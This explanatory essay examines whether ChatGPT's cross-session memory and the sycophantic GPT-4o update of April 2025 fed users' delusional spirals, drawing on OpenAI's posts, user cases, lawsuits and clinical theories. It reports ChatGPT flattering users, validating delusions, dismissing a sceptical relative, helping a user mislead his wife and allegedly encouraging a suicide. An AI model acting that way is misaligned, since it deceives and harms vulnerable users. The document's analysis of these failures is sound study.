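# Chatbot memory, sycophancy and delusional spirals: the mental-health criticism and the evidence

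## What OpenAI changed in April 2025 and what it admitted

In 2025 newspapers and magazines reported on people who came to hold delusions (fixed beliefs that do not yield to contrary evidence) during long exchanges with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's ChatGPT. The press calls such cases "AI psychosis", while clinicians call them AI-associated delusions, which implies no particular diagnosis or cause. Some users, relatives, clinicians and litigants blamed ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations, together with its tendency to flatter and agree. It is hard to say how much memory is to blame, partly because OpenAI expanded the feature and released an unusually flattering version of its main model about two weeks apart, in April 2025.

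### How a chatbot remembers

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, retains nothing from one reply to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the application gives the model the conversation so far, and the model generates its reply from that text. The text a model can take into account when it writes a reply is called the context window, and it is the model's only memory within a single conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the limit for one ChatGPT model in August 2025 was 196,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly the length of a long novel.

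Cross-session memory carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, and OpenAI has built it in two ways. The first, saved memories, stores short notes about the user, which ChatGPT can make when asked or unprompted. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish on it. In the later method, reference to chat history, a background process uses many past conversations to build a picture of the user that includes things mentioned only in passing. This method doesn't need a list of notes. OpenAI calls the process "dreaming" and describes it in *Dreaming*, its 2026 account of how the feature developed.

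Either way, the new conversation starts with material from old ones. "Accumulated context" here means all the earlier dialogue that shapes a reply, whether from the same conversation or through memory.

Users got the two kinds of memory at different times. Plus and Pro are ChatGPT's paid plans for individuals, and Team, Enterprise and Edu are for organisations.

| Date | Kind of memory | Who received it |
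|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Saved memories, as a test | A small share of Free and Plus users |
| 29 April 2024 | Saved memories | Plus users, except in Europe and Korea |
| 5 September 2024 | Saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| 10 April 2025 | Reference to all past chats | Plus and Pro users outside Europe; Team, Enterprise and Edu to follow within weeks |
| 8 May 2025 | Reference to all past chats | Plus and Pro users in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, off by default |
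| 3 June 2025 | A lighter version covering recent chats | Free users; those in the same European countries had to switch it on |

Other sources give different dates. The New York Times, in an article that also ran as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, put the release of "cross-chat memory" in February 2025. It may have meant a trial version that had reached some Plus and free users at random, which TestingCatalog's *Improved ChatGPT memory feature reaches more users on mobile and desktop* reported around 22 February. A paper from King's College London cites an OpenAI page of February 2024. OpenAI announced its first test of saved memories on that page, dated 13 February 2024, and later added the news of September 2024, April 2025 and June 2025 at the top without changing the date, which probably explains the discrepancy.

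For most paying users outside Europe, the right date is 10 April 2025. This matters for individual cases, because someone on the free plan who got into trouble in March 2025 would have had saved memories at most, unless the trial included their account.

### How training on ratings produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the relevant part of the company's training process. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct,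 helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

The relative weight of the signals decides what the model learns. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × (accuracy) + w₂ × (user approval)

Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. In this invented example, a frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.62. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and over many such comparisons the model learns to flatter. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people tend to prefer praise. In the article that DT Next carried, former OpenAI board member Helen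 Toner attributed the problem to that preference.

In the May post, OpenAI said GPT-4o had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In August 2025 it defined sycophancy more narrowly, as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". The broader description is the relevant one for delusions, because a chatbot can confirm a user's belief that they are under surveillance without flattering them.

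### The update and the rollback

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal measures.

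The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is the most detailed outside account. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

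The people who tried HH by hand were less happy with it. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' concerns.

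OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the argument. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Anthropic, a rival lab, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) as a stopgap. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

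The rollback returned users to the late March version, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that the March version was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left a milder form of the problem in place, which matters for cases of delusion that date from May or June.

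### The sentence about memory

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company addressed memory in a longer post on 2 May, writing that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it".

OpenAI admitted only that memory had made things worse in some cases, and did not accept that it made the model more sycophantic in general. It did not say how many cases there were, describe any of them, or specify whether it meant saved notes or chat history. The second half of the sentence is a weak defence, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and so would not have been well placed to notice a broad effect of memory on it. OpenAI also reported no comparison of the same model with memory on and off, which would be the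 obvious check.

The post also lists improvements in how the model incorporates memory among the changes in the April update, and OpenAI's release note of 25 April mentions "optimizing when it saves memories". These changes to GPT-4o were separate from the feature that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, which came out on 10 April. The rollback reversed the changes to the model but left that feature in place. OpenAI extended it to paying users in Europe on 8 May, nine days after announcing the rollback.

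OpenAI dealt with April's excess sycophancy while leaving chat history in place. If anything, I think this suggests that training was the main source of the problem.

It leaves open whether memory then deepened the effect for particular users, as OpenAI had conceded. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said he had been "very suspicious" of the new memory feature. He similarly thought memory might be part of the story, "though not definitively the cause".

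### Later admissions

Over the following months OpenAI admitted more, though mostly not about memory. On 4 August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare and introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that violates its own rules. The post also described a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might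 miss the danger and subtly reinforce the belief by showing curiosity.

This is evidence both for and against the argument about memory. If length alone weakens the safeguards, a user can get into serious trouble in one very long chat with memory switched off. But OpenAI also said that it was still researching how to make safeguards hold across several conversations. So in August 2025, ChatGPT could carry a user's projects and preferences from one chat to the next, while the company was still working out how to carry over warning signs.

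*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, some of whom were also in the first group, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people.

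Detecting something so rare means accepting false alarms, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. The estimates also don't show what caused the symptoms, since some people in any population that large will be psychotic or manic whatever software they use. The figure could miss users with one false belief and no other symptoms, because OpenAI classed isolated delusions as a less severe signal and focused first on psychosis and mania. The company did not compare users with memory on and off.

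OpenAI reported in the same post that clinicians who compared responses in difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from its predecessor, GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71 to 77% of cases across the categories they rated, so their judgments are a somewhat imprecise standard.

### What became of the memory feature

OpenAI has kept cross-session memory and made it stronger. Outside Europe, accounts with memory enabled automatically got the version that draws on chat history. Users have been able to turn memory off since the first test in 2024, and they can also use a temporary chat, which creates no memories. Since 29 September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to turn memory off for the teenager. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that turning memory off does not delete past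 chats, and that ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it on again.

On 15 October 2025 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT manage saved memories automatically, keeping some more prominent than others based on how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. This is sensible for details such as a user's diet or job, but if someone spends hours a day on a single false idea, it would presumably push that idea to the top. OpenAI has published nothing on whether this happens. In January 2026 the company made ChatGPT better at finding specific details in old chats, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reported, and began to show users which past chats it had drawn on.

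The largest change came in June 2026, when OpenAI started rolling out a new version of dreaming, first to Plus and Pro users in the United States. It continually updates a broad summary of the user, which the user can read and correct. OpenAI judged the new system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. All three criteria measure how well ChatGPT remembers, so they would not show whether remembering makes it more likely to agree with the user.

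*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which OpenAI introduced in May 2026 to address risk across conversations. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises. They are separate from the memory that personalises replies, and they do not cover delusions. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

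### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and some users protested that they had lost a friend. Five days later the company brought the old model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business, enterprise and education customers could use it inside custom versions of the chatbot until 3 April. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and conversational style its admirers had asked for. It did not give sycophancy or delusions as a reason.

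## What users, families and lawsuits say about memory

OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it described none of them. The public cases come from former users, their relatives and their lawyers. Many of them blame memory, at least in part. Few can show that it played a part, because a chatbot that keeps returning to a false idea looks much the same whether the idea comes from last week's chat or from earlier in the current one.

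### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks's. On 6 May 2025, Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. The exchange became a delusional spiral, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other and build up a false belief. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks came to believe that he had founded a new branch of mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments. He later gave his chat history to the New York Times, whose article DT Next republished. The history contained 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT.

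Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Each time, it reassured him. At midnight on the first day, eight hours after the question about pi, it told him he was "not even remotely crazy".

Reality testing means checking a belief against outside evidence or other people's judgement, but Brooks mostly checked his with ChatGPT, which was the source of the belief. When he wrote on 19 May that his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT used its history with Brooks to dismiss the brother's judgement. The reply, which Brooks's lawyers reproduce in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), said the brother "wasn't here for the whole process" and added that "he doesn't know what I know".

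The April update cannot by itself explain what happened to Brooks, because OpenAI had finished withdrawing it a week before he asked about pi. Sycophancy can still explain it, since the version OpenAI restored also flattered users.

Brooks began on ChatGPT's free plan, which then offered only saved memories. Within the first week he hit its limits and upgraded, which let ChatGPT draw on all his past chats. So unless his account was in the February trial, ChatGPT had very probably called his ideas revolutionary and told him he was sane before it could use those chats. The feature may have helped sustain his belief in those ideas over the next two weeks, but it is unlikely to have started it.

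A million words is several times what even the 196,000-token context window of August 2025 could hold, so by the third week no single reply could have drawn on the whole exchange. The story still held together, so something must have carried it from chat to chat. That could have been memory, or Brooks retelling the story each time.

### Why Gemini disagreed

Helen Toner, who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who base what comes next on what has already happened in the scene. Once the scene is about an earth-shattering discovery, a suggestion to get some sleep no longer fits. A new chat should end the scene, but Toner said that with memory on, "it's actually not fresh".

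Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, gives a harmless example. He asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, and the result included a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives, though he hadn't mentioned the town in that chat. He then got ChatGPT to show him its summary of his past chats. He thought the summary was sensible and didn't give undue weight to the occasional silly conversation. Brooks's conversations about mathematics were frequent, so even a fair summary of his May would have been full of them.

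Late in May, Brooks described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and it rated the chance that they were real as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The reporters attributed this to Gemini receiving the complete claim in a first message instead of piece by piece.

They also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, through Anthropic's and Google's developer interfaces, and asked each model to answer Brooks's next message. Both models went along with the story at whatever point they entered the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

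Gemini therefore accepted the story only when it had the history. This is good evidence that accumulated context matters, though the comparison is informal, since Brooks may have used a different Gemini model at work and went to it looking for a verdict. But cross-session memory wasn't necessary for a model to go along with the story, because the excerpts were all shorter than 20 messages, which any chatbot can hold in its context window with memory switched off. Memory could still deprive a user of the clean start that helped Brooks.

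In Brooks's case too, factors other than memory and sycophancy may have contributed. He was using more cannabis than usual, and the clinicians who commented on the case disagree about whether he was ill.

### When memory itself looks like evidence

James, a technology worker in upstate New York who goes by his middle name in the press, treated the memory feature as a sign that ChatGPT was alive. CNN's Gold, in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, reported that he began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT in May 2025. Until about June, he had to upload files of old chats to continue earlier conversations. Then ChatGPT began recalling them without the files. "And that's when I was like, I need to get you out of here," he told Gold. During the nine-week episode, he spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to house the chatbot, and ChatGPT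 helped him mislead his wife about what the computer was for.

Gold attributed the new ability to a larger context window, but cross-session memory is the feature that allows recall across separate chats, and *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, identifies the ability as cross-session memory. If James was on the free plan, the date would fit the release of the lighter version of memory to free users on 3 June.

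Memory's role here had little to do with flattery. James saw an ability he couldn't explain and inferred a mind behind it. The feature didn't give him the idea, since he had already been considering whether an AI could be sentient and had been supplying the continuity himself by uploading his old chats. But it seems to have led him from speculating about a sentient AI to trying to rescue one. A clear notice about what had changed might have kept him from taking the new ability as evidence of a mind.

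Sem, a 45-year-old with a history of mental health problems, told Rolling Stone that ChatGPT seemed to remember what he had told it to forget (Klee, 2025, *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, 4 May). He wanted help with coding and had asked ChatGPT to behave like a person, and it gave itself a name from Greek myth. The character then appeared in projects where he had told ChatGPT to ignore earlier conversations, so he deleted all of ChatGPT's saved memories and his chat history. When he opened a new chat and typed a one-word greeting, the character answered under the same name.

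Nobody has established the cause, but there are ordinary explanations. If Sem had put his request for a human manner into custom instructions, which OpenAI treats as a separate setting, it would have survived the deletion. The background summary might not yet have reflected the deletion. Or the model might tend to produce that sort of character anyway. A reader commenting on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a 2025 forum essay, observed that GPT-4o drifts towards the same mystical themes even in chats without history.

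Sem knew that ChatGPT wasn't sentient by any established definition, so his experience doesn't count as a delusion. But the character's persistence "seemed so impossible" to him that he kept questioning it, and he began to wonder about his own mind. His case is weak evidence that memory causes delusions, but better evidence that users can't tell what a chatbot remembers and that some of them come up with stranger explanations for what it does.

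### Declines that began in April, and some that did not

Klee's article also describes a case that neither April change can explain. A woman named Kat said that by 2022 her husband was using AI to write his texts to her and analyse their relationship. They separated in August 2023. When they met in February 2025, he believed that he was under surveillance and that AI had helped him recover a memory of a babysitter trying to drown him. ChatGPT had offered saved memories since 2024, but his obsession began before then.

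Another account in the article points towards the model as the cause. A teacher said her partner had come to believe within four or five weeks that ChatGPT was teaching him to talk to God. She persuaded him that the GPT-4o update had a problem, and his claims became less extreme after he switched to an earlier model. If his memory settings stayed the same, the change of model made the difference.

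People who blame memory tend to do so because of when the spirals began. In *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Micky Small, a 54-year-old screenwriter in Los Angeles, told CBS News that many people she knows "started to spiral because of that memory change" in April 2025. She had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half. Her own spiral began when she asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together. It answered correctly, then added that they had been "building worlds" for "much longer". Small already believed in past lives, and ChatGPT went on to tell her that she had lived thousands of them. It also told her she would meet her soulmate at a beach, then at a bookshop, but nobody came to either place.

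Memory helps a chatbot answer questions about shared history. Adding invented lifetimes to the answer is a separate fault, which can occur in a single chat.

Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old entrepreneur in Ohio with a background in coding, asked ChatGPT for parenting advice in the spring of 2025 and ended up discussing his own childhood in an abusive religious community. ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent six months trying to build a free therapy chatbot, sleeping about four hours a night. *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* (Dupré, Futurism, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had no logical explanation for feeling manipulated "other than the long-term memory", and that he "gave it so much context to grab from". The chatbot had taken on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth.

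Dupré also spoke to a man whose former wife believes she found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He had compared experiences by phone with another husband in the same position. When he mentioned the date of the memory update, the other man said it "aligns perfectly", though supplying the date may have led him to agree. Other people told Dupré that the chatbot suddenly felt like a friend who knew them.

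The clearest example of fixation in Dupré's article involves no delusion. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. For weeks afterwards, it steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage, even though he objected. Memory, rather than flattery, explains this. Repeatedly bringing up a false belief in the same way could plausibly sustain it.

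These accounts are also less independent than they look. Brooks, James, Small and Nicholls all belong to the Human Line, a support group Brooks helped found, and James and Nicholls first recognised what had happened to them in press coverage of Brooks. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), members spent much of the group's early days studying chat transcripts and learning how language models work. People who do that together tend to reach the same explanation, whether or not it is right.

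### The lawsuits

Dupré counted more than 20 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, injury or death. Several cite memory. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT used memories from earlier conversations to keep him engaged. They also allege that OpenAI turned the feature on by default and that it "magnifies invalid thinking and cognitive distortions". OpenAI told NPR that the group of cases including his is "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

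The complaint is stronger on agreement than on memory. An analyst using OpenAI's own classifiers found unwavering agreement in about 86% of ChatGPT's more than 200 replies in one conversation. There is no comparable measurement for memory. The lawyers point to a 24 May message in which ChatGPT listed Brooks's skipped meals and calls to security agencies, but ChatGPT could have taken these details from the same chat. The lawyers also define memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is a different phenomenon with a similar name.

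Similar claims in several suits are not separate pieces of evidence. The *Amended Complaint* (2025) that Brooks's lawyers filed for Jacob Irwin, another user, opens with accusations in almost the same words as Brooks's. In a suit over a murder-suicide, the law firm Hagens Berman also pairs memory with sycophancy, alleging that ChatGPT used memory to build on a man's ideas over time and confirmed his delusions.

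Stephanie Gray's suit concerns emotional dependence more than delusion. Her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2025, and she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Dupré, the complaint accuses OpenAI of using GPT-4o's expanded memory "to create deeper intimacy", and logs of his last conversation show ChatGPT referring to earlier ones about his childhood and interests. Those logs are more direct evidence that ChatGPT used its memory than Brooks's lawyers offer.

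However, Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* dates the start of his alleged dependence to late 2024, when ChatGPT had saved memories but could not yet refer to past chats. He was also in therapy and taking medication after a long relationship ended. OpenAI told CBS News for *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* that the death was "a very tragic situation", that it was reviewing the filings and that it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

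### The argument from timing

Individual stories can't show whether spirals became more common after April 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest thing to a count. The team, mostly from King's College London, analysed 185 reports that people submitted through the Human Line's website, 95 about themselves and 90 about someone else. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Only 86 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and these dates cluster in the second and third quarters of 2025. The team notes that the sycophantic update and cross-chat memory both arrived in April, but says the cluster may merely reflect growing use.

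Dates given by month or quarter can't distinguish the effects of OpenAI's memory expansion on 10 April from those of its model update in late April, about two weeks later. An earlier model update, on 27 March, is another possible cause. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) traces the spread of chatbot personas that reinforce their users' false beliefs, and finds almost none before January 2025, a few after that and a boom "right at the start of April". Lopez considers the March update a likelier cause than the late April one, and lists the memory expansion as another leading candidate. If the boom did begin in the first days of April, neither the memory expansion nor the late April update can have started it.

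Growing use would produce more cases even if the risk to each user stayed the same. ChatGPT went from 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to 900 million by February 2026. That would explain a rise in cases, but not a peak in the middle of 2025. The fall after that peak may not be real, because the survey closed on 2 February 2026 and someone whose trouble began in November had little time to recover, recognise it and fill in a form. A real fall in late 2025 would weaken the case that memory was to blame, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, while the memory feature stayed and had reached more people.

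The survey's start date is as much a problem as its end date. It opened on 7 August 2025, the week the New York Times published Brooks's story and mentioned his support group. People with recent episodes were best placed to recognise themselves and respond. Before the spring of 2025, few people would have thought to blame a chatbot or known where to report an episode. Kat heard of others like her former husband only when a Reddit thread about "ChatGPT induced psychosis" spread that spring, years after his troubles began. Other early cases may have gone unreported, which would make the later cluster look sharper than it was.

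The reports also come from people who were looking for somewhere to describe harm. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line and co-wrote the study, began by messaging about 25 people who had posted on Reddit. Around ten replied, and six of those described a death or a hospitalisation. The later web form reached more people, but nobody verified their accounts or diagnoses. The clinicians who read the accounts agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions (kappa 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). None of the 13 questions on the form for relatives and friends covered whether memory was on or which plan the person used.

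The essay *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* suggests that the stories have "all the hallmarks of a moral panic", since a product with so many users will inevitably have some who become psychotic. But it also proposes that memory is part of the reason ChatGPT appears in so many of the stories. The survey gives little support to the claim about memory. ChatGPT accounted for 68% of the reports, which is no more than one would expect when it had 700 million weekly users and its competitors had tens of millions.

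OpenAI's staggered release would allow a better test. The sycophantic update went into ChatGPT's default model, while the ability to refer to past chats went first to paying users outside Europe. If that feature drove the spirals, the cases from April and May should be concentrated among those users, whereas if the model drove them, cases should appear across plans and regions roughly in line with use. The survey, with 26 reports from Europe, is too small to settle this, but OpenAI's account records might. Brooks was on the free plan when his spiral began, so his case would be evidence that the model was responsible.

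## What clinicians argue about attachment and continuity

Psychiatrists have proposed several explanations for how being remembered by a chatbot could change what a person believes, which the dates of reported cases can't explain. Most of these are still theories. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis: six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on written vignettes. Some of the theories give memory a large role, while others don't depend on it.

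### Confirmation and mania

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in August 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. ChatGPT had no cross-session memory then, and his argument doesn't depend on it. In his account, someone mentions an odd idea, a sycophantic chatbot supports it, and the person comes back with a bolder version, and this repeats until the idea becomes a conviction. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard said he was quite certain that chatbots can cause delusions, but that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone tests the hypothesis.

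He has also proposed that chatbots can lead to mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, by a separate route that doesn't require endorsing a false belief. In his account, the chatbot matches the user's elation, keeps up with racing thoughts, encourages sexual pursuits and is available all night, so the user loses sleep.

Østergaard tested this by opening a new, free ChatGPT account and pretending to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised him, drafted a suggestive message to a waitress he said he had flirted with at a family dinner, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency that follows the planets. He concedes that he may have steered it toward these responses. Because the account was new, ChatGPT had no earlier conversations to draw on, so memory played no part in whatever went wrong.

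### A delusion shared by two

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, pay more attention to the chatbot's side of the exchange. Their team includes psychiatrists who have seen similar patterns in British clinics and employees of Microsoft and Google DeepMind. They describe a loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user responds with more certainty. That response becomes part of the context for the chatbot's next reply, which goes further than the last. They compare the result to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

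To illustrate the loop, they had one copy of a small OpenAI model play an employee with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about people, because a language model played the user and the team told the chatbot which attitude to take, from suspicious to inquisitive. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It found that real users' chat logs fit a two-way loop better than one-way influence.

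Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, accept the comparison with *folie à deux* only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to share and doesn't start with a delusion to pass on. In their view, the user and the chatbot build the delusion together, with nobody present to object.

Dohnány and colleagues mention memory only briefly, as one of the capabilities of future systems, though ChatGPT already had it by July 2025. The feedback loop they describe depends on the text of the current conversation. With memory, the loop could continue in the next conversation, after a break that might otherwise have interrupted it.

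### Theories that give memory a part

Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, and editor-in-chief of Psychiatric News, assigns memory a much larger role. He proposes a loop with four components: the chatbot's mirroring of the user's emotions, its flattery, its memory, and the user's existing vulnerability. The podcast *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* calls persistent memory a "digital scaffold" for the delusion. In its example, a lonely man named Brandon tells his AI companion on Monday that he thinks a colleague is sabotaging his work. The companion stores this and on Wednesday treats the sabotage as fact.

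The mechanism is plausible, and it depends on how the chatbot words its stored notes, which someone could check. A note that the user *suspects* a colleague of sabotage would do less harm than a note that the colleague *is* a saboteur. But Brandon is a composite of several real cases, so his story illustrates the theory without supporting it. The podcast's wording may not be Preda's, because he used Google's NotebookLM to generate the dialogue from his written report.

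Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, psychiatrists at King's College London, start from how people weigh testimony. With Quinton Deeley, they argue in *Playing with the dials of belief* that users treat a chatbot's replies as testimony about the world, and that settings such as memory and interpersonal manner affect how much weight the testimony gets. A simplified version uses Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

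Suppose a user puts the odds of having made a great discovery at 1 to 10, or about 9%. If the user multiplies those odds by 1.1 each time the chatbot agrees, ten agreements raise the probability to about 21%. If the chatbot seems like a well-informed friend and the user multiplies by 1.5 instead, ten agreements raise it to about 85%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest increase in trust can compound. The user's mistake is to treat ten agreements from one chatbot as independent opinions. They are even less independent when the chatbot can refer back to its earlier ones.

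In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) hypothesize that a chatbot's persona, memory and warmth might increase this weight, and they liken the effect of these features to that of a drug. Researchers could test memory's contribution by giving people identical advice from a chatbot that remembers them and from one that doesn't.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) include memory features among the ways developers optimise chatbots to satisfy users, and call sycophancy a recognised consequence of that optimisation. If they are right, OpenAI was wrong to doubt that memory broadly increases sycophancy. But they cite other theoretical papers for the link, and a measurement would be more persuasive.

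In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about continuity. They argue that AI-associated delusions "could not have presented in the form they have" if chatbots had been unable to keep up one story for weeks. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Chatbots gained this ability as context windows grew enormously and several companies added memory across conversations.

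This claim is probably right about the long spirals. Allan Brooks could hardly have spent three weeks on one mathematical theory with a chatbot that forgot it every few pages. But the claim concerns all accumulated context, and memory supplies only part of that. It also concerns the form the delusions take, so it leaves open whether the same people would have become deluded about something else.

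### Being remembered and being known

The argument from attachment is that memory matters mainly because it makes users feel known, as when a chatbot recalls their divorce or a child's name. Users who feel known trust the chatbot more and tell it more. It then has more personal material to use, which makes it seem to understand them even better. Eventually they may prefer it to friends and relatives, who are more likely to tell them when an idea is wrong.

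Different clinicians support different steps of this argument. Richard Armitage, a British GP, wrote in *AI psychosis* (2025) that a chatbot's memory and its capacity for long conversations seem to feed "the illusion that users are in relationship with a technology that understands them". Augustin and colleagues connect this feeling to trust. They argue that feeling understood "may itself become a mechanism of epistemic capture", meaning that the user comes to accept the chatbot as an authority regardless of what it is validating. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* notes that personalised, emotionally meaningful exchanges encourage people to confide repeatedly.

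Dohnány and colleagues point out that a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and has no needs of its own. Socially anxious people may therefore choose it over human company and lose opportunities for reality testing. Clinicians report seeing something like this. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and lists withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms of chatbot use. Shared history can speed this up, as in Brooks's case, where ChatGPT used it to dismiss his sceptical brother.

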